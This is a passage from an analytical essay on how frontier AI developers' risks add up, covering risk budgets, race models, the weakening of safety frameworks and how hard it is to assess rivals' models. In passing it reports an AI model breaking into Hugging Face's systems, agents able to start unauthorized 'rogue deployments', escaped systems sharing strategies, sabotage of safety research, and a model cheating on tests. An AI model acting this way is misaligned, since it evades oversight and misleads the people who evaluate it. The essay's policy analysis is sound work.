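In general, a developer with probability p of causing a disaster adds p × (1 − R) to the total risk, where R is the chance that somebody else causes one anyway. R would have to be 50 per cent to halve the developer's contribution. A company could therefore say that its own risk hardly matters because of its rivals only if it thought they would probably cause a catastrophe. That argument also assumes that a second disaster would make nothing worse. If the world could survive the first, the second would do its own damage, and the tenth developer would add its full 1 per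 cent.

However, the developers' risks may not be independent. Many companies use similar training methods, and a flaw in one method could affect all of them. Systems from different companies could also make each other more dangerous. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters for ten developers. In every row, a developer on its own would carry a risk of about 1 per cent.

| How the ten risks are related | Chance of at least one disaster | Added by the tenth developer |
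|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 0.91 points |
| A 0.5% chance of a flaw that affects everyone, plus a separate 0.5% at each developer | 5.4% | 0.48 points |
| One shared flaw accounts for all the risk | 1.0% | 0 |
| Independent, plus a 0.1% chance of a disaster from each pair of developers | 13.5% | 1.7 points |

If one shared flaw accounts for all the risk, the tenth developer adds nothing to the chance of a disaster, and the argument that applies to misuse applies here too. But a shared flaw would also cause all ten systems to fail together, which could be much harder to contain. If each developer has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.4 per cent when the risks are independent, while the chance that all ten fail is 1 per cent when the flaw is fully shared.

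The last row is worse because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of developers. Ten developers form 45 pairs, and the tenth adds nine of them. Williams and colleagues worry that escaped systems could amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies and become harder to control. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists a model undermining research at another AI company among eight ways that misalignment could lead to catastrophe. An OpenAI model has already broken into Hugging Face's systems.

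The risks from different companies' models could plausibly share a cause, too. In the same report, Anthropic argued that the risk from misalignment was low partly because its models were not yet capable enough to carry out a catastrophic plan. If the same limits protect other companies, then as their models improve, all of them could lose that protection at about the same time.

A developer could also make its rivals safer, for example by publishing safety research that they use. This is part of Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier. The tenth developer would have to reduce the risk at each of the other nine by about a ninth, from 1 per cent to 0.89 per cent, to offset the 1 per cent risk it adds. A reduction of that size is not absurd, but a company that relies on this argument ought to show that its rivals have adopted its methods, that the methods work, and that it couldn't have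 done the research without building such a dangerous model.

### Small additions and a large total

Suppose the public would accept at most a 2 per cent chance of a loss-of-control disaster. Two developers with independent risks of 1 per cent each stay just within that limit. A third raises the total to almost 3 per cent, adding 0.98 percentage points, slightly less than the 1 point it would add alone. With ten such developers, the total is nearly five times the limit, though each can truthfully say that it adds less than one point.

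Misuse raises a similar problem for a different reason. In the example of M and its rival, what each company could have prevented alone came to only 0.2 of the 2.6 successful attacks a year that they could have prevented together, so neither was held responsible for the rest. With loss of control, the ten developers' separate additions come to 9.1 of the 9.6 points of total risk, so they account for nearly all of it. Even if every developer reported its addition accurately, the total would still be far too high, because no developer's decision depends on the sum.

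A small share of the risk is also easy to mistake for a small addition to it. As nine other developers join the first, its share of the risk falls from all of it to a tenth, but the amount it adds falls only from 1 point to 0.91. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that Anthropic's own risks are "relatively lower" given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A falling share would fit this definition, even though it is a poor measure of how much safer the world would be without Anthropic's models. Calling the other risks unavoidable is also a large assumption, because although one company may be unable to avoid the risk from its rivals, a government that regulates all of them might be able to reduce it.

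### Dividing a risk budget

One way to control the total risk is to set a limit on it and give each developer a share. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they don't propose dividing a total among companies.

The limits they cite from other industries mostly apply to each unit of activity, which avoids the problem of division. American aviation counts dangerous failures per flight-hour, so twice as many flights may bring twice as many failures. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as "broadly acceptable" if it is below one in a million per plant-year. Someone exposed to ten plants, each just under that limit, would face a combined risk close to ten in a million a year. Few people live near ten nuclear plants, but a loss-of-control disaster at any frontier developer could affect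 everyone. A limit for each developer therefore protects the public only if somebody also limits the number of developers or tightens the limit as that number grows.

Suppose a regulator divides a risk budget of 2 per cent equally among ten developers, so that each gets about 0.2 per cent. If an eleventh arrives, each share falls to about 0.18 per cent, and the first ten have to improve their safeguards because of a decision they didn't make. They would therefore have a strong reason to keep newcomers out. A large company might also try to split itself in two to claim a second share.

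The regulator could instead divide the budget by use, giving more to developers with more users. This works well for accidents, because it sets a limit per user and a newcomer's allowance grows as it attracts customers. But it works badly for loss of control, because a model can be dangerous before it has any customers. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by a misaligned model to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety. A newcomer with no users would get no allowance for such a system, however carefully it worked, while a company with a popular chatbot would get a large allowance that it could use for reckless research.

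Dividing a shared risk allowance according to capability gives the largest share to the developer with the most powerful model, and that developer probably needs it most. But it also rewards companies for building more dangerous models. A newcomer that is far behind reduces the other developers' shares only a little at first, and reduces them more as it catches up.

If the rule were first come, first served, two developers with a 1 per cent risk each would use up the budget, and a third would have to wait until one of the first two reduced its risk or left. The total would stay within the limit, and companies could plan ahead because a newcomer would not change their obligations. But developers would hurry to cross the threshold before the budget ran out, and a careful one that took an extra year over its safeguards might find no room left.

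None of these rules is clearly best for every kind of harm. Giving each developer a share based on use is reasonable for accidents. For loss of control, a regulator might do better to require each developer to reduce its risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a standard Koessler and colleagues mention from other industries. The regulator would then refuse further approvals once the estimated total risk reached the limit. This would still favour early developers, but it would not let them keep a large allowance they could easily do without.

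Any such budget needs estimates of each developer's risk, and Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits may encourage companies to produce artificially low ones. Companies would be more tempted to do this if they needed a low estimate to release a valuable product.

A fixed total also has the opposite effect to a competitor clause. If a careless rival uses up more of the acceptable risk, everyone else has to be stricter. That would protect the public, but it would be unfair to careful companies unless somebody could make the rival keep to its share.

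### When AI does the research

Automated AI research is the hardest case because a second developer crossing the threshold can change how fast the others progress. Anthropic gives it a separate threshold in its policy partly because faster AI progress could make all the other dangers develop very quickly.

AI may speed up researchers' work much more than it speeds up overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so if the extra speed comes from algorithms, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms requires both researchers' labour and scarce computing power to test ideas. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms,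 or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. She calls the figure very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. METR's range for the overall acceleration is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Suppose the leading developer is ahead by an amount of progress that normally takes six months. A rival that automates its research and doubles its pace can reach the leader's current position in three months. The leader then has half as long to pause and work on safety before it loses its lead, and its managers may decide not to pause at all. The rival's crossing of the threshold therefore puts pressure on the leader as well as adding another chance of disaster. Just learning how the leader crossed the threshold might help a rival,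 which is why Anthropic removed so much of the evidence from METR's public assessment.

On the other hand, a rival's head start can make restraint less useful. If the leader stops, the world reaches the next dangerous level up to three months later, but that date doesn't change if a developer in second place stops. Someone who cares mainly about when the first very dangerous system arrives will therefore see little reason for a follower to hold back.

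Whether the risks add up depends largely on whether the first system to cross the threshold determines what happens afterwards. Suppose a careful leader has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of its system and a careless rival has a 5 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 5.95 per cent, and the leader reduces it to 5 per cent by stopping. But if the first system becomes so powerful that later ones no longer matter, the risk is 1 per cent when the leader gets there first, and stopping raises it to 5 per cent by letting the rival win.

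Cotra's argument gives some support to the second view. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and even a short lead could become decisive. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic had the analysis of possible bottlenecks redacted. But for the second view to hold, the leader would also have to use its advantage to stop dangerous systems elsewhere and be right that its own system was safer. A racing company has an incentive to believe both, and the extra speed leaves it less time to check.

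### Who estimates the total

METR comes closest to estimating aggregate risk. Its *Progress Report* (2025) sets out a goal of regularly assessing whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. METR planned to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and then combine the results.

The first attempt was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly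 robust against security measures. METR expected such deployments could become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

This judgement covered what agents at the four companies could do, not how likely one of them was to cause a catastrophe. It left out accidents among the public, misuse and every other developer. Companies could also withdraw without METR disclosing it, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. These conditions may have been necessary to get the companies to take part, but they make it hard to use the report to divide up responsibility.

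Governments have more power to demand information. METR's president described industry-wide patterns in AI agent risks to a US Senate subcommittee in September (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The most prominent international assessment, which the British government commissioned from more than 100 experts, sorts its findings by type of harm (AI Governance Tracker, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). That helps a government see which dangers are real, but it doesn't add up the risk from each developer.

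*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government get figures by requiring insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers would have a financial reason to ask whether several developers could fail together, because they would then have to pay all the claims at once. The method would still need a credible model of how such disasters happen, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes many unresolved questions about such models.

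Companies' own risk reports can't simply be added together. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". If ten developers reported a "low" risk, the combined risk would be about 1 per cent if each meant 0.1 per cent, but 9.6 per cent if each meant 1 per cent.

In its policy, Anthropic explains the February 2026 rewrite by saying that, for society, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". For loss of control, this principle gives a company little reason to relax, since its rivals' risks barely reduce the risk it adds, so Anthropic's argument has to rest on what its rivals would do if it paused. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the August report's attention to both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given other developers. But the policy's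 extra requirements for marginal-risk decisions depend on Anthropic's own judgement of the industry-wide risk, and Anthropic has no outside estimate to check that judgement against.

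## Whether comparison with rivals lowers standards step by step

The combined risk from many developers depends on how careful each one is, and their level of care can change over time. If companies judge their models against one another's, a decision by one changes the baseline for the rest. Critics fear a ratchet, in which each crossed threshold or relaxed safeguard becomes the baseline that justifies the next. Standards could then fall a long way without any company deciding that they should.

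### Sudden drops and slow creep

Comparison can lower standards all at once. Suppose four companies score 90, 85, 80 and 75 out of 100 for protection against misuse, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model that scores 20. If the four may match the least careful developer, all of them can drop to 20 immediately. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that irresponsible developers might release risky models and shift the baseline for everyone.

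Standards can also fall slowly, even without a careless newcomer. Suppose a company may release any model that adds no more than 5 units of risk to the baseline. The permitted level of risk can keep rising only if each release then becomes part of the baseline.

| Releases so far | Most risk allowed if the baseline moves | Most risk allowed if the baseline is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
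| 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 |

With a moving baseline, ten companies can each obey the rule and together add ten times the risk that any one of them was allowed to add. A limit on added risk cannot prevent this "risk creep", because no single model exceeds the limit.

The fixed baseline caps the total at 5 only if companies count everything already on the market. If ten companies each compare just their own model with the world of 2023, each might find that its model adds 5 units, and the total could reach 50 again. This problem matters mainly for the risks of accidents and loss of control, which add up across developers.

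A moving baseline can also fall. Suppose each release may add 5 units of risk. If better screening of DNA orders cuts the existing risk from 20 units to 10, the next release may raise it only to 15 instead of 25. Gradual increases in the baseline become permanent when nothing reverses them, as when a developer has published a model's weights and can't withdraw them.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to cut corners on safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the winner determines what happens to everyone. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e,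 where e measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose there are two teams, the leader is ahead in capability by an amount d, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − d. Doing so is worth almost s − d to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever s is greater than d/e. To stay in front, the leader chooses

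s = d/e,

or full safety if its lead is at least as large as e.

With enmity at its maximum of 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the follower closes the gap to 0.2, the chance rises to 80 per cent. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the chance is only 20 per cent. So a rival can make the leader less careful just by catching up, even before releasing anything.

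In the model, disaster can also become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the average lead is a third and the average chance of disaster rises to about 67 per cent. A team that knows it is behind has a strong reason to take risks, and the leader has to respond. Policies that depend on rivals require companies to learn more about one another, so in this model they make the race more dangerous.

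The model describes a single race in which each team makes one decision, so it explains a sudden drop in standards better than a gradual decline. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down. This is reasonable for a pause in training, but less so for a filter on a finished product, which may drive away customers but does little to slow research. The model also leaves out regulators, courts and customers who prefer a safer product, any of which could reward a careful company.

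### Staying more careful than the worst rival

OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival partly guards against standards falling step by step. In the example of the newcomer at 20, a company with this rule could drop to 21 but no further, so it could not become the least careful developer.

However, the floor is only as high as the worst rival's protection. If another newcomer arrives at 10, the company may drop to 11.

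Mistakes can lower standards even if no company intends to be careless. Suppose two companies, with protection levels of 90 and 60, both follow the rule, but each underestimates the other's protection by 10 points. The company at 90 thinks its rival is at 50 and drops to 51. The rival thinks the first company is now at 41, so it drops to 42. The first company then drops to 33. After each step, both companies believe they are the more careful one.

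Standards can fall step by step even if companies overestimate each other's safeguards as often as they underestimate them. Under a rule that only permits relaxation, a company may loosen its safeguards when it underestimates a rival's, but it doesn't tighten them when it overestimates a rival's, so the errors don't cancel out.

OpenAI's other conditions should help, because they rule out acting on a guess about the rival. But small increases in risk could also add up, even if OpenAI judges that each change doesn't "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. If "meaningfully" meant more than 5 per cent, ten increases just within the limit would together raise the risk by about 63 per cent. OpenAI could prevent this by comparing the risk after each relaxation with the risk before the first one, and by giving each relaxation an expiry date so that someone has to justify it again.

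The Frontier Model Forum suggests a different remedy, in which developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to know what that baseline is. Companies that made this promise could not start a decline in standards, but they could still follow one, because a developer that had promised nothing could lower the baseline for all of them.

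### How safety frameworks changed between 2023 and 2026

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions during the study, so its detailed comparison over time covers just those two. It lists two ways xAI's framework became weaker between February and August 2025, and five ways Google DeepMind's did between versions 2.0 and 3.0.

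xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. It also replaced "would" with "may" in many places. For example, it had undertaken to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, and now said only that it might notify them.

Google DeepMind described its monitoring of released models in vaguer terms and made some updates to its safety arguments optional. It also stopped naming the three internal councils that reviewed its decisions and made several thresholds less precise. The remaining change allowed Google to consider, when deciding on a release, the small amount of risk its model added to the risk from rivals' models.

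So only one of the seven changes was about rivals, and even that one had a precedent. The Frontier Model Forum found that Google's earlier framework allowed weaker security for models no more capable than widely available ones.

One of Google's less precise thresholds shows how standards could creep without any reference to rivals. Version 2.0 covered models that could substantially accelerate AI research compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, and gave a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 compared the pace with "historical rates" without giving dates. If "historical" includes the previous year, research could speed up by half every year and reach more than five times its original pace after four years without ever doubling in a single year. Google may not intend to read its threshold this way, but the earlier wording would have ruled out that reading.

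Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can change its published text without changing what it does, and that some revisions may correct poorly chosen commitments. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether either applies here. The study contrasts this with Anthropic, which explained at length why it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Five of the nine had published safety frameworks. According to the index, four of those five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The researcher who led the evidence collection told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that Anthropic and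 OpenAI had made their pledges depend on competitors, while Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped theirs entirely.

Her account of Anthropic is too simple. She said the company would now consider a pause only if its competitors did the same. But Anthropic's policy also requires it to delay if it has a dangerous model and a clear lead, whatever its competitors do. She is right that the new commitment is much narrower than the old one.

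The index is better evidence that companies weakened their pledges than of why they did. Its reviewers graded companies and wrote comments, but did not compare versions line by line. Its most relevant claim, that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", came from one reviewer, and the index does not show that any other company weakened its framework because Anthropic had. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to give less weight to the panel's description of the changes, but not to doubt the changes themselves, which anyone can read.

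The reasons that companies gave are mixed.

| Change | Stated reason | Do rivals come into it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic widens its exception for rivals (October 2024) | Its own added risk would be small | Yes |
| OpenAI adds a clause on rivals (April 2025) | A careless rival reduces how much harm OpenAI's safeguards can prevent | Yes |
| xAI weakens two kinds of commitment (August 2025) | No clear justification | No |
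| Google DeepMind weakens five provisions (September 2025) | No clear justification | In one of the five |
| Anthropic drops its general commitment to pause (February 2026) | Inconclusive tests, slow governments, safeguards that one company can't achieve, and the danger of letting careless rivals lead | Yes, among other reasons |

Meta is a poor fit for the idea that comparison with rivals lowers standards step by step. The index lists it among the companies that retreated from pausing, but since April 2026 its thresholds have depended less on what others have released.

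Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons doesn't fit the step-by-step pattern either. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described the company's baseline as fixed at 2023. Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold but kept that date, so three years of rivals' releases have not raised the baseline. The new wording may be demanding for reasons unrelated to rivals' models.

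Looser biology safeguards wouldn't necessarily be evidence of a ratchet either. If Anthropic exempts verified researchers because its filters can't reliably tell them from weapon-makers, it would have the same reason to do so without competitors. The exemption would be part of a ratchet if Anthropic justified it by pointing to a rival's weaker filter, and another company then justified its own exemption by pointing to Anthropic's.

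### When companies slowed down instead

The Future of Life Institute observed in July that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had spoken in favour of being able to slow or pause AI development. But every proposal required companies in several countries to stop together on terms they could verify, and no company had offered to stop first.

In August, OpenAI slowed down without such an agreement, after finding that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI defines this threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cited this finding and the separate breach of Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI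 training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the same day that the company had paused some training. OpenAI also set out to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring of models' written reasoning.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and so needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. It decided to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work, so it accepted some of the drawbacks that advocates of looser filters complain about. It released the model broadly on 3 September, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protection against harmful cyber actions.

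This is good evidence that a threshold can still lead a company to tighten its safeguards during a close race. OpenAI could have decided that Astra fell just short of Critical, as a company worried about rivals might be tempted to do. But the general release came only 16 days after the August announcement, so the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would do if safety required a year's delay.

It also does not show how OpenAI would respond to a careless rival. The most prominent rival model with comparable abilities was Anthropic's Mythos, which, according to the Future of Life Institute, had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working exploits for them. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so OpenAI had no unrestricted equivalent to match.

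OpenAI also had reasons outside its framework to be careful. Its models had just caused a serious breach. In June, the US Commerce Department had ordered the suspension of an Anthropic model within days of its release, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. A company in that position might strengthen its safeguards partly to keep its product on the market.

Anthropic took similar steps in November, when it announced a training delay of at least six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models. In the race model, a leader should become less careful as rivals catch up, but Anthropic slowed down shortly after Meta's October releases. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but he is now convinced that companies must slow down enough to get through this period safely.

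One explanation is that the race model leaves out something important to Anthropic, such as its reputation or its influence on legislation. Amodei presents the company's steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants Congress to adopt, so the delay may help Anthropic persuade others as well as reduce its own risk. The company may also be able to accept a delay of six weeks but not six months. The delay will raise standards permanently only if Anthropic makes it part of its policy, other companies copy it, or governments require something like it.

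### Whether competition can raise standards

In a more general answer to the fear of a ratchet, Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom but argues that it can also produce a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and becomes more attractive to employees and customers as a result. Its rivals then adopt the practice to avoid losing them.

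His main example is recruitment. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He adds that the leading company has the most of this influence, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He concedes that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

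The spread of safety frameworks gives some support to the view that comparison with rivals can raise standards. OpenAI followed Anthropic's example within months, and ten more companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. Public rankings may have a similar effect. The chair of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that companies had shown little interest at first in the survey for its AI Safety Index, whereas five of the nine companies completed the latest one. However, xAI, which had responded to every earlier edition, didn't respond to this one.

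Most companies have not copied the best parts of one another's frameworks, which suggests that competition does not spread good practices quickly. When Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks, the median was 18 per cent and the highest score was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices would earn 75 per cent and the median company scored 20 per cent. Governance includes measures that other industries have used for years, such as internal audits and risk committees, so a lack of technical knowledge does not explain the gap.

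These scores suggest that companies readily copied the idea of having a framework but were much slower to copy its more demanding contents. The scores cover a short period when the frameworks were still new, though, so copying may just take longer. The pattern would make sense if recruits and customers can easily see whether a company has a policy but can't easily judge how good it is. Amodei's account is therefore most convincing for practices that outsiders can recognise, and less convincing for the strength of a filter or the care that goes into a test.

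Law may also explain some of the improvements. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Amodei points out that Anthropic committed on its own to having evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and that a White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. That might be an example of one company leading others to raise their standards, but if rivals adopt the practice, the government may deserve as much credit as competition.

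### How much of the record is a ratchet

The record would show a ratchet if standards fell, companies lowered them because of rivals, and each lower standard helped to justify another. The evidence that standards fell is strong, at least for pledges to pause. The evidence that companies lowered them because of rivals is mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google explicitly considered rivals, but rivals do not appear in most of the changes that Stelling and colleagues found.

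There is very little evidence that companies used one relaxation to justify the next. None is known to have cited another's weaker framework to justify lowering a safeguard. The closest evidence is the spread of provisions on rivals. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, Google made its adoption of protocols partly dependent on others in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April. Each company may have found such a provision easier to publish because another already had one. But all three faced the same competition and may have reached the idea independently. Google and Anthropic later removed those provisions, although both kept or added others that refer to rivals.

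A simpler explanation for much of the decline is that the promises became harder to keep. In 2023, a pledge to pause required little sacrifice because no model was close to the relevant thresholds. By 2026, several were close or past them, and keeping the pledge could have meant giving up a lead. That gives a company a reason to weaken its promise even if every rival is careful. Anthropic's other stated reasons, such as inconclusive tests and slow governments, also have merit.

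Competition is still part of this explanation, since a lead is valuable only if someone else is behind. But the remedy depends on whether standards fall mainly through a ratchet of comparisons with rivals or through pressure not to fall behind. Fixed baselines and a ban on citing rivals would do much to stop a ratchet. Under pressure not to fall behind, a company that may not cite its rivals will find another reason to weaken its promise, or will weaken it without giving a reason. xAI and Google DeepMind largely gave no reason for weakening theirs in 2025.

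The timing of future changes could help distinguish the two. If a ratchet is at work, companies will relax their standards soon after a rival does, even if their own models are far from a threshold. If cost is the main cause, they will do so when their own models get close to one. Anthropic's February rewrite fits the second pattern better, because the company's tests could no longer rule out serious biological risk and it didn't cite any recent weakening of a rival's policy. One case can't settle the matter, though, and a company may blame rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway, or avoid mentioning them because that would look bad.

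Gradual decline is hard to detect because each step is small and may have a reasonable explanation. Stelling and colleagues point out that a clear statement of how much risk a company will accept would make any later weakening visible. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on this, mostly because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. If a company published a figure for the risk it accepts and explained every change to it, outsiders could see whether ten small revisions had left that figure at 5 units or raised it to 50.

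## Checking whether a rival's model has really crossed a threshold

Developers are often unsure whether their own models have crossed a threshold, and they know much less about anyone else's. When Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for them. Its policy required the protections unless it could establish that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic could remove them later if it found that Opus 4 had not reached the threshold.

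In 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Outside reviewers who studied the public evidence thought this was probably right but found the evidence thin. The conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that human participants in an automated test of RNA sequence design had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with more. Anthropic had let outsiders check a similar version of the model for some other dangers but disclosed no such check for chemical and biological weapons.

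METR found a more basic error in Anthropic's February 2026 case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed from Anthropic's report alone.

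According to Williams and colleagues, a developer that wants to lower its safeguards because of a rival has to judge that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. OpenAI's clause requires rigorous confirmation of the first two, but Williams and colleagues found that no company's framework explained how it would make these judgments. All three have to be right, and if a developer is 80 per cent sure of each and the possible errors are unrelated, the chance of that is only 51 per cent.

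### What a rival says about its own model

The easiest evidence to get about a rival's capability is what the rival publishes, which usually includes scores on public benchmarks. These scores can make a model look much closer to the frontier than it is.

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public test of fixing software bugs, DeepSeek's model scored 74 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 79. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

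CAISI also combined results from many tests into one scale, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than DeepSeek's model, which means its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high.

DeepSeek may have reported its results accurately, and CAISI reproduced its score on one science benchmark. But DeepSeek chose which results to publish, while CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance. Models may also have seen the answers to public benchmarks during training.

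A rival's results can also be mixed. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it reported a higher score than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public benchmark for finding software flaws. But the model did worse than Western ones on other security and coding benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). A company that wanted to loosen its cyber filters could cite only the CyberGym score.

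Warnings from a rival are also hard to interpret. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. The warning may well have been sincere, but it was also good advertising for the model.

A high score may not reflect the ability the test is meant to measure. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests by the security company Irregular in which the model violated its instructions. Someone who saw only the final answers would have overestimated the model's ability.

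### Testing a closed model from outside

A developer can buy access to a rival's closed model and test it, but usually can't switch off the refusals that hide what the model could do.

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models, including five closed ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). Its tests of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge also measured how often models refused. The lab could not rule out that most of the models had passed its "yellow line", an early warning level, and said any further claim would need more detailed work. This uncertainty is a good reason for a developer to be careful with its own model, but it does not establish that a rival's model is dangerous.

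Access through someone else's servers can also restrict which tests are possible. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined Kimi K3 before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release the weights. They explain in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the hosting arrangement limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models.

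In another test, Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a way through, so one success is weak evidence that the model could break into a well-defended company.

Government institutes can get better access to closed models than a competitor can. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of American models without their developers' separate filters, although the models could still refuse requests on their own. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent. OpenAI could not have measured Mythos Preview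 this way as an ordinary customer, because Anthropic had restricted access to it.

A developer cannot buy access to a model that a rival uses only internally. OpenAI's clause covers such models, but evidence that one had crossed a threshold would have to come from the rival or from someone the rival had given access.

### Testing downloaded weights

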